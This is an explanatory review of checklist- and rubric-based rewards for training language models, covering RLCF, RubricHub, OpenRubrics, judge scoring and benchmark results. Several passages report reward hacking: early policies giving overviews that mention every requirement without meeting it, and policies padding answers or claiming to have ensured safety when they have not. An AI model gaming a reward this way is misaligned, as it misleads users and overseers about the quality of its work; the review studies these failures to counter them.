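# Checklist-based feedback for training language models with prompt-specific criteria

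## What is checklist feedback, and what is it meant to replace?

Checklist feedback is a method of training language models to follow instructions. For each prompt, a language model writes a short list of yes/no requirements. A judge, usually also a language model, scores sampled responses on every requirement, and the combined scores determine which responses the model in training should imitate and which it should avoid. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, named their version Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF). They hoped to improve on three older sources of feedback, including reward models.

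### Training on judgements

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. This stage, called pre-training, does not by itself teach the model to do what a user asks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that even very large models can give untruthful, toxic or unhelpful answers. Developers therefore continue the training in two steps. In the first, instruction finetuning, the model imitates example responses that annotators wrote. In the second, the model produces its own responses, each response receives a score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The model being trained is usually called the policy, and the score is called the reward.

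Ouyang and colleagues trained language models using people's rankings of model outputs. Evaluators preferred the answers of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. But people cannot rank every response that a policy produces during training, so developers usually use a reward model instead, which learns from preference data to give any response a single quality score. A judge also scores responses, but it is a general language model without that special training. It receives the prompt, the response and written instructions on how to score.

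Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the typical training objective as

max over θ of E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π_θ ‖ π_ref )

Here x is a prompt, y is a response that the policy π_θ produces, and r is the reward. The second term measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model π_ref, normally an earlier version of the policy, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The formula accounts for the actual quality of a response only through r, so where the two differ, training favors responses with higher reward over better ones.

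Researchers call the result reward hacking, where the policy raises the measured reward while moving away from the quality the reward was meant to measure. Viswanathan and colleagues saw this in their first experiments with checklists, when some of their models produced high-level overviews of an answer instead of answering, presumably because an overview can mention every requirement without meeting it. They then added a fixed item to every checklist, called the universal requirement, under which the response must address the request directly and suit its context.

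### Three older sources of feedback

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check a response exactly, by comparing it with a known solution or by running the code. Rewards based on these checks are hard to dispute, but they are narrow. Viswanathan and colleagues object that they teach only exact correctness or adherence to a format, and ignore whether a response stays on topic or has a suitable style. Most requests to an assistant have no answer key. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that even when an answer can be verified, developers must still decide what to reward and by how much, since they may also care about consistency, style or length.

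Reward models can be used far more widely, because they can score any response to any prompt. However, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) says that they need preference data and can be opaque, since a score of 0.7 comes with no reasons. Viswanathan and colleagues call a reward model's notion of reward "arbitrary" and argue that this leads to reward hacking. In their example, the prompt is "make a sentence with 'dense'", and two responses are both about a forest and both contain the word. Skywork, a reward model then ranked fourth on a public leaderboard, gave them 33.1 and 8.0, while a checklist judge gave them 97.3 and 96.6. If a reward model gives two equally good sentences such different scores, a policy trained on those scores will learn something from the difference, but it is unclear what.

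That is a single hand-picked prompt. In the same paper, Skywork does better than checklist scores on RewardBench, a standard test of how well a scorer predicts which of two responses is better. So the case against reward models is about using them to train a policy, and a developer who only wants to predict preferences has little reason to switch to checklists.

The remaining option is to have a capable language model judge the responses. Some developers give the judge one general instruction, and others give it a few principles. UltraFeedback, a method from 2023, has the judge rate instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty separately, then averages the ratings. Viswanathan and colleagues object that the judge must still determine which aspects of a particular response to a particular prompt matter. Learning from judgements depends on judging a response being easier than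 writing one, a difference researchers call the generator-verifier gap. Having to find the criteria first makes judging harder and narrows that gap. A longer list of principles helps only if some fixed list can cover every prompt.

In one example, a judge scored two Spanish translations of a simple greeting. Without a checklist, it gave 100 points to both a correct translation and a string of incoherent fragments in several languages. With a checklist, it gave them 95.2 and 0.0. The program that checked the checklist by code passed both, which shows that exact checks can miss what a reader would see at once.

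### What makes a list a checklist

Viswanathan and colleagues define a checklist as a sequence of requirements that belongs to one instruction and meets three conditions. Every requirement is a yes/no question. Its answer depends on the response under examination. And a response is acceptable if and only if the answer to every requirement is yes. For the prompt about "dense", the checklist has two items:

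1. Does the generated text contain the word "dense"? (importance 100 out of 100)
2. Is the generated text a coherent and grammatically correct sentence? (importance 75 out of 100)

The last condition is by far the most demanding, and it makes two claims. The first is that a single "no" makes a response unacceptable, so the list may not ask for anything the prompt does not call for. The authors call such a list *natural*. The second is that a "yes" on every item makes a response acceptable, so the list must cover every failure that would spoil it. The authors call such a list *comprehensive*, and the whole method depends on this requirement. For example, the sentence "Dense is a word" passes both items above, but it probably would not satisfy a learner who wanted to see the word in use.

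They also want each item to be objective, so that a judge or a program can settle it, and atomic, so that it concerns only one aspect of quality. They want this because mistakenly rewarding a bad response often does more damage in reinforcement learning than failing to reward a good one.

RLCF's scoring does not enforce the "if and only if" in its definition, which is best read as a description of what the list should contain. The items carry importance weights, the judge scores each from 0 to 100 instead of answering yes or no, and a response that fails one item still earns points for the others. *AutoChecklist* (2026), a software package for generating and scoring checklists, says that yes/no answers avoid both the subjectivity of numerical ratings and position bias, the tendency of a judge to favour a response because of its place in a comparison. RLCF removes the comparison by scoring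 each response on its own. It still relies on numerical ratings, though of narrower questions.

### Constitutions, rubrics and checklists

Researchers used written criteria to train language models before they used checklists. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant to be harmless using about ten plain-language principles, which they called a constitution, and no human labels for harm. In the first stage, the assistant answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, criticised its answers according to a principle, rewrote them, and learned from the rewritten versions. In the second stage, it produced pairs of responses, and a language model chose the better response in each pair according to a principle. A preference model (another name for a reward model) learned from these choices and from human judgements of helpfulness, then supplied the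 reward. Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human feedback.

One aim of Bai and colleagues was to make the goals of training easy to inspect. Ordinary training on human feedback uses tens of thousands of labels, which nobody can read through and summarize, whereas anyone can read ten principles. RLCF shares this aim but differs from Constitutional AI in two ways. First, it uses a separate checklist for each prompt, whereas a constitution is the same for every prompt. No general principle will mention the word "dense"; at best, the judge can apply a principle such as preferring the response that follows the instruction, and must still work out what that involves. Second, RLCF scores the checklist items directly and combines the results only at the end. In Constitutional AI, the policy learns from a trained model's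 scores, so people can read the principles, but the reward is still a single unexplained number.

Viswanathan and colleagues compared RLCF with UltraFeedback's four fixed principles and left a comparison with Constitutional AI to future work, so their results don't show that checklists work better than constitutions. The two methods also had different purposes. Bai and colleagues wanted to make models harmless, whereas RLCF is meant to improve instruction following, and Viswanathan and colleagues say they did not design it as a substitute for safety training.

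Between the two, checklists were used to evaluate models but not to train them. TICK, a 2024 method, used a language model to write a checklist for each prompt, then used the checklist to assess and improve responses. Checklists moved into training in July 2025 with RLCF. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which appeared the same month, used prompt-specific criteria to reward a policy during reinforcement learning. Viswanathan and colleagues believed RLCF was the first work to use this kind of checklist for training, and reported that it was the only method they compared that improved their model on all five benchmarks. Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues, who developed TICK, have since turned prompt-specific checklists into a training reward in *Check Your Work* (2026), as an alternative to what they call "opaque, monolithic scores".

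By August 2026 there was enough of this work for Shan and Shao to survey it. Their overview of methods has nineteen entries, most dated 2026, and extends to software agents, images and audio. They also find rubric-like criteria in the technical reports of large commercial models, including Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. Those reports only partly document the practice, so it is hard to tell how much of the models' training depends on it.

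Shan and Shao treat a constitution and a prompt-specific list of criteria, or rubric, as the same kind of object at different levels of generality. They borrow notation from probability. A constitution is a prior P(R), a distribution over possible criteria before the prompt is known, and a rubric is drawn from P(R | x), the distribution once the prompt x is known. RLCF doesn't actually calculate probabilities over criteria, because it writes one list per prompt and treats it as given. Shan and Shao acknowledge this and call their framework an analytical abstraction. The framework leads them to a useful description of reward hacking as overfitting to one particular wording of what the user wanted. For example, a policy may pad its answers to look complete, or claim to have ensured safety when it hasn't. They present this "linguistic reward hacking" as their own synthesis of the literature,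 not as an established finding.

"Rubric" is a broader term than "checklist". In Shan and Shao's usage, it covers any structured set of criteria for judging a response, and may describe several levels of performance on each criterion, as a teacher's marking scheme does. A checklist has only yes/no items, so its results are easy to add up but rather coarse. Many researchers ignore the distinction. *Rubrics as Rewards* describes its rubrics as "checklist-style supervision", and Viswanathan and colleagues changed "checklist feedback" to "rubrics" in the last lines of their abstract between the July 2025 preprint and the conference version, although their method stayed the same.

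All these versions introduce a dependence on the model that does the checking. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* observes that rubrics extend structured rewards beyond checkable domains but rely heavily on this model. A prompt-specific list also depends on the person or model that writes it.

### The procedure in outline

RLCF begins with 130,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. A large model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, writes a checklist for each prompt and gives every item an importance weight. The policy then produces two responses to each prompt. In the main experiment, the policy is a model from the same family with about a tenth as many parameters. The large model scores both responses on every item, and a verifier program also contributes a result for items that code can check exactly. Each response's checklist score is the weighted average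 of its item scores. The response with the higher score is labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected", and RLCF discards pairs that differ too little. The policy trains on the remaining pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the chosen responses more probable relative to the rejected ones without a separate reward model. Although the method's name includes "reinforcement learning", the policy produces all its responses before this training starts, and the pairs stay fixed. *Rubrics as Rewards*, by contrast, scores new responses as the policy changes.

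## How is a checklist written for a single prompt?

The simplest way to write a checklist is to give a language model the prompt and ask for a list of requirements. Viswanathan and colleagues call this direct generation and take the method from Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues, who used it to produce TICK's checklists. Direct generation needs no sample responses or human labels, so a developer can easily repeat it for every prompt in a large collection.

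A prompt mentions only what the user thought to mention, so a checklist written from the prompt alone can miss other requirements. Suppose a user asks for a vegan soup recipe in under 200 words. A model working only from this prompt will probably write questions about whether the text is a soup recipe, whether the soup is vegan, and whether the text has fewer than 200 words. A recipe with no quantities could pass all three. Viswanathan and colleagues warn that generating a checklist directly from the prompt risks merely repeating the prompt, which may make the checklist less comprehensive and less objective.

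### Starting from responses that fail

Their alternative, candidate-based generation, treats a requirement as any aspect of an instruction that makes a response fail when it is missing. An obvious way to find such aspects is to look at some responses and work out what is wrong with them. The procedure has three steps:

1. Models from the Qwen2.5 family with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters respond to the prompt. The range of sizes is meant to produce responses of varying quality.
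2. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, receives the prompt and these responses, and writes a checklist of all their possible failure modes.
3. The same large model gives each item an importance weight from 0 to 100.

One prompt in the training data is a question about how dyspraxia, a disorder of movement and coordination, affects the delivery of incident command in the fire service. Its checklist has five items: whether the text explains the effect (weight 100), has a logical flow (90), covers multiple ways in which dyspraxia matters (80), is free of irrelevant information (75), and is concise (75). Only the first item restates the prompt, and the rest correspond to common faults of weak answers. No item covers factual accuracy, so a fluent and well-organized answer with invented facts could score well.

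Sample responses should help for two reasons. First, they can reveal expectations that the user never stated, such as the quantities in a recipe. Second, training depends on differences between responses, so an item that every response passes contributes nothing. Items that describe real failures are more likely to distinguish responses. The largest of the four small models is also the same size as the policy, so its mistakes are probably similar to those that training should correct.

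The method can still miss a failure if none of the sampled responses contains it, or if the large model doesn't notice it. Lists built on weak models' mistakes may also become less useful as models improve. *Rubricon* (2026) points out that much of the literature never tests how well generated lists score responses from later, stronger models.

### Which lists are better?

Viswanathan and colleagues compared the two methods on InFoBench, a benchmark of 500 prompts that tests whether models follow detailed instructions. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote the checklists for both methods. GPT-4o then rated the checklists for all 500 prompts without being told which method had produced them. The researchers did the same evaluation by hand on the first 50 prompts of the benchmark's easier half. Both evaluations covered the four properties the researchers want in a checklist and ended with a choice of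 the better list overall.

| Property | Candidate-based, by hand | Direct, by hand | Candidate-based, GPT-4o | Direct, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 93.9 | 94.9 | 85.1 | 88.0 |
| Objectiveness | 91.9 | 88.5 | 89.7 | 88.9 |
| Comprehensiveness | 82.0 | 74.0 | 64.8 | 69.2 |
| Atomicity | 90.0 | 68.0 | 99.0 | 98.6 |
| Preferred overall (%) | 56.0 | 38.0 | 51.2 | 40.6 |

In both evaluations, the candidate-based lists did better overall, but the direct lists were rated slightly more natural. The difference in naturalness makes sense, since a model looking for faults may add requirements that aren't in the prompt. The conciseness item in the dyspraxia list is arguably an example.

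The largest difference in the hand ratings is in atomicity (whether each item contains only one question), where candidate-based lists score 22 points higher than direct lists. GPT-4o gave both methods almost full marks for atomicity. Either the direct lists for the other 450 prompts were much better separated into single questions, or GPT-4o rarely detects items that combine two questions.

Candidate-based lists score 8 points higher on comprehensiveness when evaluated by hand, but 4.4 points lower when evaluated by GPT-4o. Viswanathan and colleagues write that the "directional trends are consistent" between the two evaluations, which is true of the other rows but not this one. The disagreement matters because the main reason to show the writer any responses was to cover the relevant failures.

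GPT-4o and the authors may have disagreed because they rated different sets of prompts. Candidate-based lists could be more complete for easy prompts and less complete for hard ones, but the paper does not give GPT-4o's ratings for the 50 prompts that the authors rated. The raters may also have understood "complete" differently. GPT-4o may have checked whether the list included everything in the prompt, which is what a direct list does best, while the authors may have looked for failures that the prompt does not mention. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

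The hand ratings are also a small sample. The overall preference of 56% to 38% is 28 prompts against 19, a split that could easily arise by chance. GPT-4o's preference, 256 prompts against 203, is less likely to be due to chance. So there is fair evidence that a strong model rates candidate-based lists higher, but no clear evidence that they are more comprehensive.

### Which lists train better models?

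Viswanathan and colleagues also ran RLCF with each kind of list, because a list that looks better may not be more useful for training. They started each run from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested the resulting models on three benchmarks. IFEval uses code to check formatting rules. InFoBench measures the share of requirements that a response meets. FollowBench has a soft score for the share of constraints satisfied and a hard score for how often a response satisfies all of them.

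| Benchmark | Before RLCF | Direct lists | Candidate-based lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, average of four scores | 77.3 | 75.8 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench, overall | 78.1 | 84.3 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench, soft | 82.6 | 82.5 | 84.4 |
| FollowBench, hard | 71.4 | 72.8 | 75.3 |

(The original table prints 76.9 as the IFEval average for direct lists, but the four scores beside it average 75.8.)

Candidate-based and direct lists each raised the InFoBench score by about six points. Candidate-based lists raised FollowBench's hard score by 3.9 points, while direct lists raised it by 1.4. Training with direct lists lowered the policy's IFEval score. Direct lists may have done better on InFoBench than on the other benchmarks because InFoBench also breaks each prompt into separate requirements, so a list that restates the prompt closely resembles the test.

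Viswanathan and colleagues suggest two explanations for the advantage of candidate-based lists, but they did not test either. RLCF may need detailed and objective items. Alternatively, because the policy had already been through instruction training, a list that restated the prompt may have given it little new information, while a list of likely failures gave it more.

The comparison may also be flawed, because the authors describe importance weights only for candidate-based generation. If the direct lists had no weights, the experiment changed both the generation method and the use of weights. The authors report no margins of error, and they note that their trained models varied moderately on IFEval, so the differences on IFEval are less reliable than those on FollowBench.

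On RewardBench, a specialized reward model predicted preferences better than checklist scores did. Viswanathan and colleagues wrote the checklists for that test without using reference answers or other models' responses, so the result is weak evidence about how well the checklists used in training would predict preferences.

### An item that every checklist shares

Even a checklist based on real failures can miss the ones that training produces. Some early RLCF policies, for example, gave an overview in place of an answer. The four small models had not been trained to score well on checklists, so they were not especially likely to do this, and a checklist based only on their responses would probably not guard against it.

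Viswanathan and colleagues' remedy is a universal requirement with two parts. A response must address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information, and its tone must suit the context, whether professional, friendly, formal or neutral. This item always has the maximum weight of 100. The remedy had a precedent in 2023 work by Sun and colleagues, who saw a similar problem when they trained policies with a reward model that accepts written instructions, and added three instructions of their own choosing in every case.

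The universal requirement breaks two of RLCF's own rules for checklist items. It is not atomic, because it combines two criteria, and a word like "excessive" leaves a good deal to the judge's interpretation. It is also the only part of the checklist not derived from the prompt, so RLCF in effect adds a very short constitution to each prompt-specific list.

The universal requirement counts for less when the list is longer. It makes up 36% of the total weight for the prompt that asked for a sentence with "dense", which has two other items, and 19% in the dyspraxia list. The protection against overviews is therefore weakest when there are many other items to mention. The judge's general instructions partly make up for this by repeating the same two criteria each time the judge scores an item. Viswanathan and colleagues do not report a comparison with and without the universal requirement, so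 its effect on overviews is unknown.

### WildChecklists

Viswanathan and colleagues built WildChecklists, a dataset of 130,000 WildChat prompts with checklists produced by candidate-based generation. They removed conversations that were toxic, not in English, or longer than two turns. The dataset also includes a verifier program for each item that code can check exactly.

The whole process is automatic, which is why the dataset could be so large, but it also means that nobody read most of the lists. The ratings above concern InFoBench, whose prompts spell out their constraints, and the paper reports no similar check on WildChecklists. Many messages to a chatbot state very little, like the request for a sentence with "dense", so the quality of the list depends on how well the checklist writer guesses what else the user wants.

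### Using strong responses as a guide

RLCF uses weak responses to identify what can go wrong. Strong responses can also guide the writing of a checklist, since they show what a good answer contains. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses strong responses at two points in a longer procedure called coarse-to-fine generation.

First, a model receives the prompt, a reference response, and general principles for writing criteria. The principles include covering both explicit and implicit requirements, limiting each item to one subject, and making every item verifiable from observable evidence. Li and colleagues add the reference response because they find that checklists written from the prompt alone tend to contain generic or invented criteria.

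If the writer treats incidental features of a reference response as requirements, the checklist will penalize good answers that take another approach. Li and colleagues similarly warn that a single writer's blind spots may make the standards too narrow. In the second stage, they therefore collect lists from several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and have a model merge them by removing duplicates and resolving conflicts.

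The third stage makes the list harder to satisfy, so that a strong policy that already passes the ordinary items still has room to improve. Li and colleagues pick two responses that score highly on the merged list and ask a model what would distinguish an exceptional response from a merely excellent one. They add the answers to the list as new items. For example, "Is the code correct?" might lead to an item on whether the code handles an edge case within a given running time.

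These harder items no longer fit Viswanathan and colleagues' definition of a checklist, under which a response that fails any item is unacceptable. A correct program is still acceptable even if a faster one exists, so RubricHub's lists are better understood as scales of quality. The finished lists for medical and writing prompts average more than 30 items, above the 3 to 25 recommended in the principles. The dataset contains about 110,000 prompts with their lists, and more than half of them concern medicine or science.

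Li and colleagues measured what each stage adds by training Qwen3-14B-Base with reinforcement learning on successive versions of the checklists. They tested the resulting models on two medical benchmarks, HealthBench and LLMEval-Med.

| Lists used in training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| None (model before training) | 22.8 | 50.3 |
| Written by GPT-5.1 from the prompt | 60.9 | 71.7 |
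| With a reference response and principles | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| Merged from several models | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| With harder items added | 66.2 | 79.5 |

Every stage helped, but direct generation accounts for 38.1 of the 43.4 points gained on HealthBench and 21.4 of the 29.2 gained on LLMEval-Med. Direct lists did much less for RLCF on FollowBench. The obvious difference is that Li and colleagues began with a base model that had not yet learned to act as an assistant, so it could learn a lot even from a list that restated the prompt. This fits the suggestion by Viswanathan and colleagues that a policy with earlier instruction training gains little from such a list. However, the two experiments also differ in their list writers, training methods and benchmarks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

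Li and colleagues also rewrote the lists for the questions in *Rubrics as Rewards*, leaving the questions unchanged. The new lists raised the HealthBench score from 47.7 to 62.1, and the score on ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions, from 76.7 to 82.5. The new lists came from more recent models as well as a new procedure, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to the gains.

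The procedure requires several frontier models and good responses for every prompt. Once the checklists exist, other developers can train a smaller model on them to write new ones. *GenRubric* (2026) does this with 180,000 examples from RubricHub's public release. It adds 27,000 more examples on code, finance, law and research, which include checklist items that penalize explicit, observable errors.

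### Contrasting a better response with a worse one

A single response does not show which of its features matter. A pair of responses with a known winner gives more information, because the checklist has to capture why one is better. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) builds its checklists from such comparisons. A model receives the prompt and two or more responses ranked by preference, then writes two kinds of item. Hard rules are requirements that the prompt states explicitly. Principles are more general qualities that the better response has and the worse one lacks.

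For a prompt that asks for a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs, the checklist has three hard rules, including the length limit, and five principles, including original expressions and a consistent tone. One of the two responses being compared ran over the limit. Two of the reward models that Liu and colleagues tested still ranked it higher, while their own checklist-based model ranked it lower because it broke the hard rule.

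Liu and colleagues then test each list by having a model use it to predict which response in each pair is better. They discard the list if its predictions match the known preferences less than half the time. For the remaining lists, they keep only the pairs that the model ranked correctly. *CDRRM* (2026) uses a similar method. It summarizes the two responses separately, generates a short list to explain the difference, and keeps the list only if it leads to the correct preference. Candidate-based generation in RLCF has no comparable test.

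These tests catch lists that favor the worse response, but they cannot show that a list is complete. A list with one useful item can score the better response higher in every pair, even if it doesn't check for serious failures that both responses share.

Liu and colleagues also require the list writer to turn each specific difference it notes between the responses into a principle that would apply in any domain. An item may not mention a concrete fact, name or event unless the user's request demands it. In their example, the writer may notice that the better response correctly describes Zeus as a myth, but may not include this observation in the final list. The judge would have to recognize an error about Zeus without help, under a general item about accuracy. This restriction makes the lists easier to reuse and less tied to one response, but it removes part of what makes a prompt-specific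 checklist useful.

The method also needs preference data, which RLCF does not. Liu and colleagues draw on several public collections, and for some scientific and medical prompts they use reward models to decide which response is better. Mistakes in those reward models can pass into the lists, and they acknowledge that their lists may reflect biases in the underlying data and models. They need the preference pairs only once, though, because they use the filtered lists to train a smaller model that writes new lists from the prompt alone.

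Liu and colleagues compared their method with RLCF by training the same policy model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their version averaged 79.5 on IFEval, against 78.6 for RLCF. On InFoBench it scored 83.0. Viswanathan and colleagues had published a score of 84.1 for RLCF, but Liu and colleagues got 81.5 when they tested the RLCF model themselves. Their version also used a specially trained judge that compares two responses directly, so the lists alone may not explain these small differences.

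### Asking human experts

People can also write the items, as physicians did for HealthBench. Physicians can include medical requirements that a general model might miss. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that detailed human-written lists separated good responses from bad ones better than broader human-written lists did. It also reports that evaluation worked better with lists written for a single prompt or a group of similar prompts than without lists.

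Expert-written checklists are hard to scale because every new prompt needs an expert's time. ResearchRubrics, another collection with detailed lists, covers 101 prompts, while WildChecklists covers more than a thousand times as many.

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, gave experts a quicker task, comparing pairs of long research reports that AI agents wrote after searching the web. To make the comparisons informative, they filtered out weak reports and kept the two best for each question. Sixteen experts, all with at least a master's degree, compared the pairs for more than 5,000 questions. At least three experts judged each pair, and the majority decided which report was better.

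A language model then learns to write lists of weighted criteria through reinforcement learning. A judge scores both reports with each list. The reward is +1 if the experts' preferred report scores higher, and −1 otherwise. A further reward comes from a language model that rates the list for coherence, coverage and relevance, and lists in the wrong format receive a penalty. On comparisons held back from training, scores based on these lists matched the experts' choice more often than scores based on generic criteria or on lists from models without this training.

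The trained writer can then produce lists for new questions without the experts. But Lv and colleagues reward a list for predicting which report the experts preferred, not for identifying their reasons. If the preferred report is also longer, a list that favors length can receive the same +1 as one that includes a criterion for the fault the experts noticed.

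## How is a response scored on each item, and how often is the judge wrong?

In RLCF, the judge reads one response and one checklist item at a time and returns a number from 0 to 100. It does this 25 times, and the average is its score for the item. If the item has a verifier program, RLCF averages the judge's score with the program's result, which is either 0 or 100. The judge is Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which also wrote the checklists, so a misunderstanding of the prompt can affect both the checklist and the scores.

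### The judge's instructions

Viswanathan and colleagues' scoring prompt contains the user's instruction, the response, the checklist item, and descriptions of five scores from 0 to 100. An optimal response gets 100, and one that is acceptable at a professional level despite minor faults gets 75. A response that works but has notable flaws gets 50, and one that shows awareness of the requirement but carries it out poorly gets 25. A response with an error that critically undermines the requirement gets 0. The judge may also choose any number between these scores, and it must write only the number.

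The prompt illustrates the scale with a request for a vegan substitute for meat, explained in one factually detailed and humorous sentence. The item in question concerns factual detail. A detailed answer without any humor still gets 100, because humor is a separate matter, while a funny answer with no facts gets 0. (The explanation of the 25-point example criticizes a claim about children loving mushrooms, which the example does not contain.)

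These instructions tell the judge to ignore any quality that the item does not imply, but they begin with three general criteria, including relevance and suitable tone. An off-topic response might lose points on one item or on all of them, depending on which instruction the judge follows.

### Why the judge scores each item 25 times

A language model judge assigns a probability to each possible score, so it may give the same response 70 on one attempt and 85 on the next. The simplest solution is to take the most probable score, the mode. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the mode with the mean, which weights every possible score by its probability. They tested four judges on pairs of responses with known preferences, and the mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons.

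The mode does worse largely because it produces ties. On a scale from 1 to 9, the most probable score was the same for both responses in 17% of pairs when GPT-4o was the judge, and in 35% when the judge was the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. In those tied pairs, the mean still identified the preferred response about 70% of the time, so the mode was discarding a slight preference that was usually correct. RLCF needs that information because it learns from the difference between two responses.

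Wang and colleagues also found that judges often did worse when they explained their reasoning before scoring. The explanation commits the judge to one line of argument, which narrows the spread of scores it might give. RLCF's judge gives no explanation. But *RubricEval* (2026), a benchmark of judges' verdicts on single items, reports that explicit reasoning improves the accuracy of yes/no verdicts. A narrower spread may do less harm when the judge gives only a yes or a no.

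RLCF estimates the mean score by sampling. If single scores have a standard deviation of s, the average of n independent scores has a standard error of s/√n. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is about 12 points for 3 samples, 9 for 5, and 4 for 25. Averaging reduces only random variation. If the judge misreads an item the same way every time, averaging 25 scores won't correct the error.

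Sampling is also expensive. Viswanathan and colleagues measured how long it took to score their training data on eight H100 GPUs.

| Samples per item | Hours |
|---|---|
| 3 | 32 |
| 5 | 40 |
| 10 | 72 |
| 25 | 92 |

Scoring time grows more slowly than the number of samples, presumably because the judge has to process the prompt and response whether it gives 3 scores or 25. Scoring still takes most of the method's compute time. Training the policy on the same hardware took about three hours.

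Policies trained with any of these sample counts did about equally well on IFEval and InFoBench. On FollowBench, fewer than 25 samples gave less consistent gains, with significant losses on "content" constraints, which narrow what an answer may say, and "situation" constraints, which set a scenario. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that a noisy score is usually good enough, but that difficult and ambiguous constraints need a steadier one. A developer with limited hardware could use five samples and cut the time by more than half, with somewhat worse results on those constraints.

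### When a program checks an item

Language models are bad at some simple checks, such as whether a text contains the letter R at least three times. For such items, RLCF has a model write a short Python function that returns true or false. The prompt tells the model to write code only if it is certain the code will check the requirement exactly, and only for matters of syntax or format, such as punctuation, the number of paragraphs or a required keyword. Otherwise, the model should defer to a "human expert", which the prompt recommends doing 95% of the time. The expert is fictional, and only the judge scores these items.

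The prompt gives an example of each case. A program can check whether a text contains any Arabic by looking for characters in the Arabic ranges, but it can't reliably check whether a curriculum includes two mid-term exams and a final, because there are many ways to describe them.

In the Spanish translation example, the model is less cautious than it should be. The two checklist items are whether the text is in Spanish and whether it is an accurate and complete translation. The program gave 100 to both the correct response and the garbled one, while the judge gave them 95.2 and 0.0. The program presumably checks the first item, since no simple function could check a translation. If so, the garbled response scores (0 + 100) / 2 = 50 on that item, which counts as functionally acceptable on the judge's scale.

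The correct response still wins easily, scoring about 98 on the same item. Viswanathan and colleagues say the judge and the program offset each other's shortcomings in this example, but only the program is wrong, and including it narrows the gap between the responses' scores.

Averaging can also weaken the effect of a correct program result. Suppose a recipe exceeds a 200-word limit. The program gives it 0 for length, but the judge miscounts and gives it 90, so the item's score is 45. If the program is exact, using its result alone would make more sense. Viswanathan and colleagues do not report trying this. They also do not test the programs before using them, unlike AutoIF, an earlier method that generates test cases and filters out poor programs.

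They trained policies with only one of the two kinds of scoring. The table gives the percentage of FollowBench responses that satisfied every constraint.

| Scoring used in training | Average | Format | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before RLCF) | 71.4 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Programs only | 73.6 | 62.7 | 59.2 |
| Judge only | 73.8 | 68.7 | 55.2 |
| Both | 75.3 | 64.0 | 66.4 |

Combining the judge's scores with the programs gives the best average. Programs should help most with format, but the policy trained on the judge's scores alone did best there. Adding programs helped most with content constraints, which code can rarely check. When RLCF started from Qwen2.5-7B before any instruction training, it worked better without the programs, at 55.3% on the same measure against 51.7% with them. So the argument for the programs is sensible, but it is not clear that they are worth including.

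### Scores or yes/no verdicts?

In much of the later work, the judge answers yes or no on each item. *Autorubric*, by Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), is a software framework for this kind of scoring. It also allows items with several graded levels but deliberately excludes continuous scores. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash as a judge on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. It matched the reference label 87% of the time on a yes/no item about factual accuracy, but only 38% to 58% of the time on four graded items. On the graded items, it was within one level of the label 85% to 93% of the time, so most of its errors there were off by only one level.

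That is not strong evidence for yes/no verdicts. The test had only one yes/no item, which may simply have been easier to judge, and there are fewer ways to get a yes/no question wrong. A yes/no verdict also loses information, because two responses that pass get the same result even if one is much better. A numerical score preserves that difference, but it also keeps more of the judge's noise.

Repeating yes/no verdicts could restore some of the detail, since 20 "yes" answers out of 25 could count as 80. Repetition seems less likely to correct mistakes. When Rao and Callison-Burch had the same model judge each item three or five times and combined the results, accuracy rose by at most 1.1 percentage points for Gemini and fell by 2.0 to 4.1 points for GPT-5.4-nano. They ran each configuration once, so differences this small may be noise. The choice of judge mattered far more in the same experiment.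 Gemini was right on about 60% of all items, GPT-5.4-nano on 51%, and Llama-3.1-8B on 19%.

A developer must also choose whether the judge sees one item at a time, as in RLCF, or the whole checklist. *RubricEval* reports that judging items separately is more accurate. Single items can still be hard to judge. GPT-4o scored only 55.97% on the harder part of *RubricEval*'s 3,486 verdicts, which is not much better than guessing, although these cases are not typical.

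Judges do somewhat better in comparisons with human graders on ordinary items. Rao and Callison-Burch used college students' answers to chemistry questions, which teaching assistants had graded on 27 yes/no items. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human verdict 78.0% of the time, and 80.7% when its prompt included five graded examples. In earlier work, a much smaller model trained specifically on this grading reached 86.8%.

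### Does a checklist bring a judge closer to people?

Judging a response item by item does not always improve agreement with human opinion. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) tested eight judges with six ways of writing checklists. The judges either chose the better of two responses or rated a single response from 1 to 5. Judges given a checklist first answered yes, no or not applicable on every item, then gave an overall verdict.

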